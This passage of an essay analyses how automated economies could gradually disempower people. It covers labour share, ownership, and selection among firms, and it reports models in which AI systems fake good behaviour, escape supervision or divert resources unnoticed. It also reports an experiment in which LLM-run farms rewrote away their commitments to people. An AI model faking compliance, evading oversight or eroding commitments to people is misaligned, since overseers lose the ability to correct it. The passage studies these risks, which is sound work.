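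States depend on people in the same way. They need soldiers and taxpayers, and educated workers pay more tax, so even a selfish government has a reason to build schools. A dictator needs police officers, who might refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than elections do, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

Explicit and implicit alignment overlap. Kulveit and colleagues list consumer choice as an explicit mechanism, but most shoppers aren't trying to steer the economy, and their choices matter because firms need customers. Strikes are deliberate, but they work only if the employer needs the strikers. If robots can do the job, workers may gain nothing by striking, even if they keep the legal right to. Automation can therefore weaken both kinds of alignment without any change in the law.

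Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even grow richer, while a rising share of economic activity has nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because automated firms outbid them for land and energy. An economy might satisfy most people's wants for a long time under relative disempowerment.

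### The ability to change course

Kulveit and colleagues would still regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources toward ends they had chosen. This suggests judging an economy by whether people could change what it does, whatever it is doing now. An economy meets this standard if people could redirect it within a reasonable time toward any of a wide range of things they might come to want, and could still change it again afterwards.

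Each part of that definition excludes some cases. If people can choose the color of their cars but can't stop a mine, the range is too narrow. A ban on a pollutant that takes effect after the fish have died comes too late. And a government that could redirect the economy only by handing it permanently to one company would lose the ability to redirect it again.

This ability is the version of corrigibility that carries over to a network. Somebody would have to test whether people had it, since they could be content without it. One test would be to order an inconvenient but harmless change in what firms produce, then measure how long the change took and how much of it the firms avoided. Even that would test only small changes, because nobody is likely to approve a trial shutdown of half the chemical industry.

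Tom Davidson, who studies risks from advanced AI, questions whether human control is so valuable. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper, he argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that keeping decisions away from a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

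The standard allows most of this. A patient who lets a surgeon operate has handed over every decision that matters for the next three hours, but can still choose another surgeon for the follow-up. Similarly, people could let AI systems run nearly everything and still meet the standard, as long as they could take the decisions back. But keeping that option open brings burdens, such as maintaining spare farms or waiting longer for approvals, and a majority could misuse it by redirecting the economy against a minority.

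### Values people would stand by

People sometimes choose things they regret, so their choices are an imperfect measure of how well an economy serves them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a wish can change as it passes from one institution to the next. A person wants to feel close to friends. The app they use records engagement, the company that owns the app reports daily active users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Three hours of compulsive scrolling counts as a success by all three measures, even if the person feels no closer to their friends.

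Their alternative, full-stack alignment, means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value. They want "thick" models of value, which have enough structure to distinguish a lasting value from an impulse, an addiction or a slogan. A ranking of options can show that someone put career ahead of family, but not whether they were ambitious or under pressure. Edelman and colleagues don't think writing values down in plain language solves the problem either, because an AI system told to be helpful still has to guess what helping means when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam.

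One existing method suggests how this could work. Oliver Klingefjord, a coauthor of the paper, and others asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. An AI interviewer then asked what they would pay attention to in making that choice. Some people who first wanted the chatbot to quote the Bible came to care about whether the girl could talk to trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one value to another would become wiser, and the researchers combined these judgments into a map of which values people considered wiser in which situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

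An economy is a much larger problem than a chatbot's reply, and people can agree that a procedure was fair even when its answer was wrong. The proposal for markets is an AI intermediary that bargains for thousands of customers at once. Today, each customer would pay the maker of an AI assistant a subscription. The intermediary might instead pay the maker according to how much the customers' lives had improved, by their own values. The maker would then have a reason to improve their lives, but also to inflate the measurements. Edelman and colleagues say the measure would have to withstand manipulation, and they describe their approach as still mostly theoretical. The intermediary would have no influence over suppliers unless its customers had money.

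Thick models are meant to work like a grammar, constraining how people express values without telling them which ones to hold. This comparison is only partly convincing, because one of the theories behind the models excludes aims that are merely means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. Someone who sincerely wanted to be rich for its own sake might object that the theory rules out one of their values.

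### Three cases that separate the standards

Suppose automated firms pay everyone on Earth $100,000 a year, but no shareholder, court or government can change what the firms do, including how much they pay. In a second economy, every firm has a human board with full legal authority, and the boards approve whatever their AI systems show them. In a third, firms respond perfectly to what customers want, but a thousand people hold all the purchasing power.

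| | Generous dividends, no control | Boards that always approve | A thousand customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value of consumption | Passes | Passes if the firms follow consumer prices | Passes |
| What people want | Passes for now, unless people want a say | Depends on the proposals | Fails for nearly everyone |
| Ability to change course | Fails | Fails if the boards would approve anything | Passes only for the thousand |
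| Values people would stand by | Probably fails | Depends on whether the boards can challenge the reasoning | Fails |

Life under the generous dividends could be very pleasant. People would keep some influence as consumers, since firms would produce less beef if everyone stopped eating it. But their purchases wouldn't affect what the firms built for one another, and nothing would force the firms to keep paying the dividends. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such a position to cattle on an industrial farm, whose feed and housing come from systems they don't understand. Edelman and colleagues would also object, because they count a loss of human agency as a failure in itself.

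The boards are harder to judge, because a board that approves everything may be paying no attention or may be supervising excellent management, and the minutes would look the same either way. Someone could test this by occasionally including a proposal that the board ought to reject, much as airports test their screeners with images of fake weapons. A board that passed might still miss subtler problems, especially if it relied on more AI to review the proposals, as Kulveit and colleagues suggest the human reviewers of an automated government might. It might also fully understand a proposal and approve it because the firm would otherwise go under, like the directors in Critch's story who stopped meeting with their AI chief executive. So a board has real power only if it would notice a bad proposal and the firm could survive its refusal.

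The economy with a thousand customers does well on market value because that standard weights people by their money. If the thousand want floating palaces, firms will build them efficiently. The example also shows that a standard based on the ability to change course must specify who has that ability. A suitable version would require that most adults, acting together, could redirect the economy without a small group's permission.

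With that addition, the ability to change course seems the best minimum standard of the four. If the other three rest on a bad measure of consumption, wants or values, people who can still redirect the economy can fix the mistake. But this ability doesn't tell them what to aim for, so they would also need the other standards. Market value will probably remain the everyday target, because it is the only one of the four that firms can compute.

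### Labor's falling share of income

Today most people influence the economy partly through their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues note that in the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and labor's share has stayed close to 60% for over a century. From these figures they conclude that the economy is mainly people producing things for other people.

The claim that labor's share of income is stable no longer looks right. The usual American measure, which goes back to 1947, divides labor compensation by the value that businesses outside farming add to the materials they buy (Nordqvist, 2026, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*). The share fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*), then to 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest on record (Bureau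 of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

Workers' share is even lower by a different calculation. Their pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which they received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This measure covers the whole economy, including government and housing, and leaves out what self-employed people earn. Kulveit and colleagues took their 60% from an international database that adds an estimate for the self-employed, so comparing it with 49.6% would exaggerate the fall. Within the business series alone, labor's share has fallen by about 13 percentage points, or a fifth, since 1960.

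AI can't explain most of the decline in labor's share of US national income. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a November speech that the decline began in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). For the half century before that, the share had stayed between roughly 60% and 65%.

A falling labor share also doesn't show directly that people are losing influence over the economy. In Kulveit and colleagues' figures, consumers spend more than workers earn, so some of the spending must already come from dividends, pensions, government benefits or borrowing. Implicit alignment also depends on whether firms need people's work, which is separate from how much they pay for it. In the steel and robot economy with workers, production would stop without them even if they earned very little. A law could also keep half of all income flowing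 to employees whom no firm needed. A better way to track implicit alignment would be to study which industries could keep running through a long strike.

Wages might also be a poor warning sign, because workers could be earning more than ever shortly before firms stop needing them. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models what happens to labor income as automation nears completion. Displacement reduces the range of tasks that require people, while augmentation makes people more productive at the tasks that remain. When displacement dominates, labor income disappears, but augmentation can sustain it in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar path, in which wages rise for a while and then collapse before the last tasks are automated.

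### Whether ownership can replace work

If wages do disappear, people might live on what they own. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* describes this hope before disputing it. Humanity would become a rentier class, contributing little and living well on the output of an AI economy it owned. The essay grants that this is possible and may be the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view.

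Davidson thinks something like it is the default. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and AI systems could invest it for them as venture capitalists do today. If AI systems earn no wages, all income comes from capital and goes to the human owners. If they do earn wages, competition should push those wages down to the cost of the computing power the systems run on, because anyone can quickly make more of them, so the systems would have nothing left to save. Governments could also tax whatever AI systems did earn.

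Competition doesn't obviously favor AI ownership, either. A person can let AI systems run a business without supervision and still own it. Such a business seems no slower than one that nobody owns, which answers the cruder argument that people must lose their property because they are slow.

Fast growth would help small savers too. Take a worker who earns $60,000 a year and has $10,000 in savings. At a 5% return, the savings bring in $500 a year. In the input-output estimates, however, a fully automated economy doubled about every 1.2 years. In von Neumann's model the interest rate equals the growth rate, which here would be about 78% a year. After five years of reinvestment, the $10,000 would become about $180,000 and would then yield roughly $140,000 a year. The worker would still need something to live on during those five years, as well as access to investments that earned the full return,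 and people with no savings to invest would not benefit in this way.

The replies to Davidson concern what ownership is worth once owners do no work. Workers can disrupt a firm immediately by staying home, but shareholders can't, because the machines keep running without them. Shareholders can sell, vote or sue, but each depends on someone else, such as a buyer, managers who respect votes, or a court that can enforce its judgments. Investors can refuse to put in new money, but this doesn't constrain a firm that grows by reinvesting its own earnings.

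Kulveit argued in a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that property rights look secure to people in Britain or the United States only because a state enforces them, and that an economy in which everyone lived on property would depend far more on the state. Davidson asked how that could be, since property already depends on the state completely. The reply on Kulveit's behalf was that people today have other ways to support themselves. Someone who can still work won't starve if they lose their savings, but a pensioner who loses a pension might.

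That reply seems to settle this point. The chance of losing one's property may be no higher than before, but the loss would be much worse, and the people facing it would have less to threaten the state with. The problem is larger if the state hands out income rather than just protecting property. Kulveit and colleagues note that a government funded by taxes on its citizens depends on their productivity and cooperation, and that this dependence is reversed when citizens live on government payments.

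States that live on oil are the closest existing test, because they need their citizens' taxes less than other states do. Edelman and colleagues observe that these states have often neglected their people despite great wealth. Norway is the usual counterexample, but it was a working democracy before it found oil. The comparison probably understates the danger, since even an oil state needs human soldiers, police officers and clerks.

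Kulveit also argued that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain's tax office descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. Kings then had considerable say over the customs and could spend the money. The office still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over what it collects or how the money is spent. Automated firms could likewise make profits in the name of human shareholders who have almost no say over the firms or the money.

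Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they had seen what happened to Louis XVI. In this view, the history resembles a violent AI takeover, followed by surrender elsewhere, more than a gradual loss of influence. The same commenter granted that persuasion may have played a part, since aristocrats read commoners who argued for giving power to the people. The example therefore shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but it is weak evidence that owners would let the power go without noticing.

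Kulveit also expects an institution's AI systems to serve the institution. He thinks the head of a large organization is often more its servant than its principal. If a government's AI systems serve the state in general, officials will end up approving what the systems recommend. If they serve the president personally, the country has moved toward dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

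Davidson asked what would cause AI systems to put the state above the people who run it. Those people could foresee the problem and change the systems' goals. If the systems really served the state, they should pursue its stated aims, which include protecting its citizens.

Kulveit's worry also applies to ordinary companies. Directors commonly owe their duties to the company itself, so an AI system that served "the company" would be following a familiar legal idea. Such a system might sincerely advise against a dividend every year, because the company could always use the money to grow. As Davidson says, the shareholders could replace the system, but only if they noticed in time and their votes still had an effect. His answer therefore assumes that people can still change course, which is what is in dispute.

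The claim that AI systems couldn't save has a similar problem. One critic said that by the same reasoning, competition would leave no company with anything to invest. But some firms do earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. The critic also suggested that AI systems could blur the line between their own consumption and spending that helps production. Davidson found this a distinctive way for an economy to shift toward what AI systems prefer, and one that would escape taxation. It would also be very hard for owners to detect, because a data center built for a firm's own purposes appears in its accounts the same way as one built to earn future dividends.

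The two sides disagree partly because they mean different things by alignment. Kulveit says his argument still holds if AI systems do what their developers want and resolve conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He agrees that it fails if "aligned" means carrying out what humanity as a whole would want after ideal reflection. Davidson thinks the first kind of alignment would solve most of the problem. Like Carl Shulman in the debate over the Production Web, he expects honest AI advisers to warn the people in charge, who are few enough to reach an agreement.

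One of Kulveit's coauthors replied that people might see the danger and accept it. A ruler or an owner could take a deal that offered a century of wealth and power, after which an AI system would inherit everything. Until then, each person who accepted would put competitive pressure on the others. No AI system deceives anybody in this scenario. Another reply was that leaders already choose bad advisers when good ones are available.

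Davidson tried to construct the best version of the argument and found it more convincing than he had expected. In a document he calls very rough, he still guesses that cases in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He doubts that everyone will lose power over the economy, though he readily accepts that most people might.

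That concession matters a great deal for whom the economy serves. Davidson expects only a small fraction of people to have significant income from capital. In the 2025 discussion, one participant noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good the advice they received. Davidson replied that such rules would concentrate economic power in the people allowed to invest. Even if he is right about everything, the result could be the economy with a thousand customers.

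Ownership could therefore replace work for most people only if most people owned something substantial, and the market won't bring that about on its own. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that responds to Kulveit and colleagues' worry, observes that the returns from automation must go somewhere and treats much of the remedy as political. Davidson suggests giving everyone a one-time stake and letting them live on the returns, so that they wouldn't depend on the state's generosity every year. Voters could probably win such a settlement more easily while firms and governments still needed their work.

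## How competition selects among automated firms

A stake in automated firms would support people only as long as the firms kept paying. A firm that pays people has less left to invest than a rival that pays nobody, so it grows more slowly, and the rival may eventually own nearly everything. This could happen without any firm breaking a promise. The process is called selection: a population of firms changes because some kinds grow faster, survive longer or produce more copies than others. Whether it threatens people depends on how large the disadvantage of paying firms is and how long it has to build up.

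### What selection needs

Selection requires that firms differ, that their differences last, and that those differences affect growth. Suppose one steel company pays 1% of its resources to shareholders each year and another pays nothing. Each keeps its policy when it opens a new mill, and money paid to shareholders can't be spent on robots. All three conditions hold, even if neither company knows the other exists.

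The economist Armen Alchian brought this reasoning into economics in 1950. Critics had pointed out that managers know too little about the future to maximize profits, as textbooks assumed. Alchian answered that markets would produce much the same pattern anyway. If thousands of drivers leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads and only one road has gas stations, the only cars still moving before long will be on that road. An economist could predict this without knowing anything about the drivers. But drivers need only a road with gas, not the best possible road, and a firm likewise needs only some profit to survive, so one that pays people could last a long time among mediocre rivals.

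In their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter identified routines as the counterpart of genes in firms. Routines are the regular ways in which a firm does things, from quoting a price to deciding how much to spend on research. A payout policy is also a routine. Routines last because employees repeat them, and they spread when a successful firm expands or a rival imitates it. Unlike organisms with their genes, firms also change routines on purpose, since a firm that is losing money will look for better ones.

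Copying a routine is hard because much of it exists only in employees' heads. Intel's engineers often couldn't tell which details of a chip plant mattered, so the company required new plants to copy existing ones in every detail, a policy it called "Copy Exactly".

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that selection favors organizations that are hard to change. Customers and lenders prefer firms that perform reliably and can account for what they did. A firm can do both only if its structure stays much the same from day to day, and the habits and rules that keep it the same also make it slow to adapt. Reorganizing is also dangerous, because for a while it leaves the firm as fragile as a new one. On this view, markets change mostly because new firms replace old ones. Inertia might preserve a firm's generous payout policy for decades while the firm's market share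 shrank.

### The Price equation and exact copies

George Price, a chemist who had taught himself genetics, published an equation in 1970 that separates these two kinds of change. In its usual form,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is a firm trait, such as the fraction of its resources a firm pays out each period, and z̄ is the average of z across all firms, with larger firms counting for more. The growth factor w is a firm's size at the end of the period divided by its size at the start, and w̄ is the average growth factor. Δ means the change over one period.

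The first term measures selection. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is negative if firms with high payouts grow more slowly, and the average payout then falls even if no firm changes its policy. The second term is the average change within firms (E stands for the average), with more weight on firms that grow more. A board that cuts its dividend and a new branch that fails to copy its parent both contribute to the second term.

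In a simple example, two firms of equal size can each grow by 85% a period, the fastest rate for the steel and robot companies when they pay nobody. One pays out 1% of its resources at the start of each period and the other pays nothing, so their growth factors are 1.8315 and 1.85. The average payout, weighted by size, starts at 0.5%, and selection lowers it to about 0.4975% after one period. If both boards also raised their payouts by 0.003 percentage points a period, the increase would outweigh the effect of selection and the average would rise. Selection this weak matters only if it continues for a long time and nothing offsets it.

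Exact copying makes it easier for selection to continue. A retailer with human staff has to train a new manager for its hundredth shop, and that manager will do some things differently, whereas an automated retailer can copy the software that runs the other ninety-nine. Copying errors no longer hide small differences between firms, so a small advantage can accumulate over many generations.

Accurate copying could also protect a payout policy. A computer can compare several copies of a file and repair any that differ, whereas living things can't stop their genes from mutating. A firm could therefore give every subsidiary it ever creates an exact copy of its instruction to pay people. It could maintain the inertia that Hannan and Freeman describe with almost no effort, although it could also rewrite all its routines overnight and restore the old version if the new one failed.

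Copying might also leave selection with less variation to act on. If ten thousand firms all run on software from three developers, there may be only three kinds of firm in terms of payouts. A single update from one developer would change thousands of firms at once, and that change would appear in the equation's second term.

### What paying people costs a firm

In the 2021 debate over the Production Web, Critch argued that organizations that use their resources only to get more will tend to beat organizations that aim to benefit people. This would happen, for example, if one of two otherwise equal firms paid out 1% of its resources each period. Its share of their combined size would fall from 50% to about 27% after 100 periods and to 0.7% after 500.

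Now suppose the firm starts with 100 units of resources and pays a fixed 1 unit each period instead. The two policies cost the same in the first period, but as the firm grows, the fixed payment soon becomes a trivial fraction of its resources, and its share settles near 49.4%. At this rate of growth, paying 1 unit a period forever is equivalent to giving away about 2.2 units at the start.

| Periods | Share if the firm pays 1% of its resources | Share if it pays a fixed 1 unit |
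|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 47.5% | 49.4% |
| 100 | 27% | 49.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 49.4% |

So Critch's claim holds for payments that grow with the firm, but fails for fixed payments if growth is fast. If the firms could grow by only 2% a period, the fixed payment would be equivalent to giving away 51 of the 100 units, and the paying firm's share would settle near 33%. At 1% growth, that firm would eventually run out of resources.

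Christiano replied to Critch that the cost of preserving human values is tiny. He estimated that if most of the economy saves 99% of its resources and one person saves 95%, that person's share falls by about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. The steel and robot economy takes 15 periods to grow that much, and the person saving 95% ends up with 54% of their original share, close to Christiano's estimate.

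The table's later rows also imply impossible growth. An economy that grew by 85% a period would be about 5 × 10²⁶ times its original size after 100 periods, and after 500 the multiple would far exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe. Growth would have to stop long before the firm that pays 1% lost most of its share.

Christiano cited an argument by Carl Shulman that relies on a limit of this kind. Shulman imagined two civilizations spreading through space, one that wants happy lives and one that wants only to spread. The first can spread almost as fast as the second and create the happy lives later. Its probes need a few extra instructions, which might slow them by one part in a trillion, leaving them a hundredth of a light-year behind after a journey of ten billion light-years. That handicap would decide an endless competition, but the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies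 permanently out of reach, so the competition ends when the two civilizations have spread almost equally far.

A firm could follow the same strategy by paying out nothing until growth stopped. People would have to live on something else in the meantime and still be in control at the end. The argument also assumes that a firm can keep what it has once growth ends. If firms kept competing for the same land and energy, a firm that paid out 1% while its rivals spent that 1% on higher bids could fall further behind for centuries.

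Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting people is tiny, but expected a larger disadvantage early on. In Critch's example, part of one culture starts to put efficient business ahead of human values, too gradually to alarm anybody. That culture pulls ahead, and its rival copies it to keep up. Consulting people may hold back a competitive firm much more than feeding them, because consultation slows the firm's growth and the resulting loss increases in proportion to the firm's size. If human review reduced a firm's growth from 85% to 80% a period, the firm would fall behind as fast as one that paid out 2.7% of its resources each period, and its share would drop from 50% to 6% in 100 periods.

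### How strongly real markets select

These calculations assume that a firm with a small advantage reliably grows faster, but real markets select much more weakly. Chad Syverson, an economist who studies productivity, found that in a typical narrow American manufacturing industry, a plant near the top of the range makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as a plant near the bottom. In China and India, the gap is more than fivefold. Gaps this large could not persist if markets quickly removed every firm that was 1% less efficient.

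In 2008, Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson studied which plants survive, using eleven products that vary little between makers, including ready-mixed concrete, white bread and block ice. Most earlier studies had data only on revenue, which made plants that charged high prices look efficient. For these products the economists also had physical quantities, so they could separate price from efficiency. Efficient plants tended to charge less. Both efficiency and strong demand helped a plant survive, but demand mattered more, so a concrete plant with loyal builders nearby could outlast a more efficient one without them.

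This is somewhat reassuring as long as the customers are people, because firms then survive by offering something people want. In a network where the customers are other firms, the same result would mean that firms survive by offering whatever those customers need.

Selection on growth is also fairly weak. In a 2015 study of manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, Giovanni Dosi and colleagues found that differences in productivity, mostly recent changes in it, explained at most about a fifth of the variation in firms' growth rates. In the United States, the link has weakened since the 1980s. Ryan Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues found in 2020 that when a business becomes more productive than its rivals, it now expands less than a similar business used to.

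Automation could remove much of the slack that lets less efficient firms survive. Efficient firms stay small partly because good managers are scarce, hiring takes months and buyers don't compare every price. An automated firm could copy its manager in seconds, and automated buyers could compare every supplier's price. Nobody has yet measured selection in such a market, so the historical evidence shows that large differences between firms can persist, but not that they always will.

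Some existing companies resemble the firms that pay nobody. Berkshire Hathaway paid one dividend in the sixty years Warren Buffett ran it, and it grew enormously without taking over the economy. Its shareholders lost nothing by going without dividends, because they could sell their shares at a higher price. In Denmark, charitable foundations control several of the largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. Steen Thomsen and colleagues have found that such companies tend to last longer than others, but they haven't displaced companies with ordinary shareholders. Both examples come from economies in which courts enforce ownership and firms depend on human workers.

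### Firms that pay no households

The ecologist Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, set out what selection might do once those restraints were gone. The paper supposes that researchers have solved the technical problem of giving AI the goals they intend, that technology is extremely advanced, and that governments mostly leave markets alone. It also assumes that firms tend to maximize growth, and that growth depends on retained earnings. For all firms together, these are

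RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

where F is what the firms produce, w is the wage, L is labor, K is capital, i is what owners receive per unit of capital, δ is the rate at which capital wears out, and g is tax. Three of the terms that firms subtract are payments to people or their governments. Selection should favor firms that reduce them.

Pueyo allows that people might keep some jobs. Machines use scarce minerals, while human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, so human labor might remain cheaper for some tasks. But wages would then fall to the minimum that workers need to survive, or to zero if machines were cheaper. Payments to owners would also fall to zero, because a firm that paid profits to households would probably lose to a firm that had no effective owner or belonged to other firms. Payments between firms cancel out in the total. The remaining demand would come from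 firms buying from each other in order to grow.

The paper compares people who live on such profits to parasites, which take resources from a body better organized than they are. Natural parasites survive heavy losses by breeding fast, which shareholders can't do. The comparison makes the payments sound more fragile than the argument shows, because Pueyo presents a thought experiment and gives no rate at which the generous firms lose. In the payout example, that rate could be anywhere from rapid to almost zero, depending on whether the payment grew with the firm.

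The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that if the economy became astronomically large, even a minute fraction of it would make everybody rich. Pueyo replies that growth might take place mostly in online services, while food would still need land that firms wanted for other purposes. Food prices would then rise, and a minute share of income might buy only a minute amount of food. Demand for biofuels has already contributed to food shortages in this way. This is the best answer to Christiano's claim that supporting people is cheap, because the cost to a firm of giving each person a fixed amount of bread could grow with the economy.

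Selection reduces voluntary payments but not a tax of 1% on every firm, because the tax slows all firms' growth by the same proportion, making the covariance in the Price equation zero. Selection would again favor lower payments if firms could move to a country with lower taxes, or if countries with lower taxes outgrew the rest. Pueyo doubts that governments could resist this pressure, since global markets already limit what they can do and firms could influence what voters want. Pueyo proposes changing what selection rewards, for example by having buyers favor firms that score well on an audited "common good balance sheet". This would make payments to people a commercial advantage, as long as the buyers were people or bodies answerable to them.

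### Refusing to trade with selfish firms

Automated firms could also reward each other. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, asks whether firms that care for people could survive by refusing to deal with those that don't. In the model, people choose the agents' first principles and have no control after that.

In the model economy, half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. Each period, every barley farm meets a random hops farm. Each farm can see its partner's principles before trading, and if both agree to trade, they make beer. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to give to people and how much to invest in expansion. Some farms close each period, and the others take them over in proportion to what they invested. A new farm inherits its owner's principles.

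Farms that share with people but trade with anyone disappear, because a selfish farm trades just as well and invests more. Sharing and also refusing selfish partners works at first, but nobody checks whether a farm really refuses them. A farm that stops refusing them loses nothing and may gain some trades. Once enough farms have stopped, selfish farms can easily find partners. A further rule, to refuse anybody who trades with selfish farms, has the same weakness, because nobody checks whether farms follow that rule either. Chassang proves that any finite list of such rules can unravel in this way, starting from the last one.

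A rule for choosing partners remains stable if it also requires partners to follow that rule. Suppose every farm refuses partners who lack any of its principles, including this one. A farm that drops any principle then loses all its partners, so in a very large population, a few farms that do this can't spread.

But this protection fails if mutations keep occurring in a population of limited size. Suppose strict farms give people half their beer. They grow faster than selfish farms only while they make up more than two-thirds of the population, because below that they turn away too much business while still giving people beer. Selfish farms therefore only need to reach one-third of a strict population by chance, while strict farms need to reach two-thirds of a selfish one. If mutations are very rare and equally likely in both directions, all the farms are strict at most (1 − s)^(N − 1) of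 the time, where s is the share that goes to people and N is the number of farms. With ten farms and s at one half, this limit is about 0.2%.

Chassang suggests a pragmatic strategy. Pragmatic farms give people nothing and trade with everybody while they are in a minority. They start to share and refuse partners only when their majority is large enough that doing so doesn't put them at a disadvantage. Under stated conditions, every farm is pragmatic and sharing for at least half the time. The drawback is that people receive nothing from pragmatic farms whenever selfishness is common.

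The paper also tested these ideas with 100 farms run by OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, in ten runs of 100 rounds for each set of principles. Agents rewrote their principles after every round, and 40 farms changed hands each round.

| Principles at the start | Share of beer given to people | Total given to people | Total beer made | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give people half | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
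| Also refuse partners who won't give 40% | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Also refuse partners who are less selective | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| As above, but relax the rules when sharing is low | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

The pragmatic farms in this test still gave people 30% when they met a partner that didn't share, which is more generous than the theory recommends. They did best, but sharing declined in their runs too. With the other three sets of principles, sharing had fallen to around 6% by the last twenty rounds.

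Agents weakened their commitment to people, attached conditions to it, or replaced it with notes about which seeds grew well, but they seldom deleted it outright. This rewriting is change within firms, the second term of the Price equation, and the experiment can't show how much of the decline it caused. A version where farms changed hands at random would remove selection and leave only the rewriting. Chassang set the rate of rewriting high to save time and money, and a firm that locked its payout rule and copied it exactly might keep its commitment much better.

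Two other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The first is that firms can show partners their principles, which raises the same problems of secrecy and proof as letting rivals read their source code. The second is that firms need each other, since a brewery that grew its own barley and hops could ignore a boycott.

### When help from people makes alignment pay

People could reward good behavior directly if AI systems still needed something from them. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, identify repair as one such need. Exact copies of the same software share the same flaws, so a single failure can stop all of them at once. If people then repair only the systems that have been useful to them, helping people improves a system's chance of surviving such a failure.

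In their model, each generation of AI has a probability p of such a shock. A copy can spend a fraction c of its resources on helping people or use everything to multiply. After a shock, people restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s. Copies may also have some ability to repair themselves. If h is that ability divided by what people can provide, and people offer repairs but no other rewards, the line of copies that grows fastest in the long run devotes this fraction of its actions to helping people:

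f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

The fraction is zero if the formula gives a negative number, and one if it gives a number above one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second reflects repairs that go to copies that didn't earn them, and the third reflects the ability to do without people.

Suppose shocks hit 2% of generations and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources. If people never misjudge a copy and copies can't repair themselves, the best line spends 20% of its actions on helping. If people judge correctly 90% of the time, that share falls to about 8%, and it reaches zero when accuracy drops below roughly 86%. Even with perfect judgment, helping no longer has a net benefit for the line once copies can provide about a fifth as much repair capacity as people.

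A self-perpetuating economy would do its own repairs, so it would be far beyond that limit. Lo and Zhao show that the help for people could end suddenly. If a line of copies can invest in its own repair capacity, it will spend on people while that gives more protection than the same spending on repair capacity would, then switch entirely to repair capacity. Growth in the number of copies can have a similar effect, because the same human repair crews have to serve more copies.

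Rewards in normal times are more promising because they don't depend on shocks. With 90% accuracy, a reward worth 12.5% of a copy's ordinary output would make up for what the copy loses by helping, and the fastest-growing line would then help people all the time. To provide such rewards, people would need to own something that automated firms wanted and keep supplying it.

People would also need to make the effort to judge AI systems, even though the benefits of better behavior go to everyone, including those who made no effort. In the model, people who judge AI systems must keep enough of the benefit for themselves or they lose out to those who don't judge. A public agency could solve this the way governments solve other problems of shared benefits, but Lo and Zhao don't model institutions.

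Direct control is not a simple substitute. In one example, helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, faking good behavior reduces it by 15%, escaping supervision reduces it by 20%, and inspectors are wrong 10% of the time. Real compliance is then the best strategy only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a copy's growth. Below that range, copies do better by accepting the penalty than by helping, and above it, honest copies that inspectors misjudge lose so much growth that faking becomes the better choice. If control later ends and people stop distinguishing between copies, a line that always helps and loses 5% of its growth by doing so will shrink, relative to a selfish line, to about 8% of its former size within fifty generations of AI.

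Helpful behavior can also survive without being enough to keep people from dying out. The model assumes that selfish AI activity reduces human population growth and helpful activity increases it. In 52% of one set of 1,000 simulations with identical starting conditions and different shocks, the human and AI populations reached a state in which both would keep growing. In most of the others, people were on course to die out. AI that can't repair itself at all never drives people to extinction in the model, because it collapses as the human population declines.

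Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Their assumption that copies choose independently, which lets a line have 20% of its copies helping people while the rest multiply, is particularly doubtful for automated firms. Firms that run identical software might all make the same choice, and the best policy would then be for all of them to help or none. In that case, with shocks in 2% of generations, a cost of 10% and perfect judgment, the limit on self-repair falls from about a fifth of human capacity to about 0.6%. Above that limit, the fastest-growing line never helps.

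### Who would breed the AI

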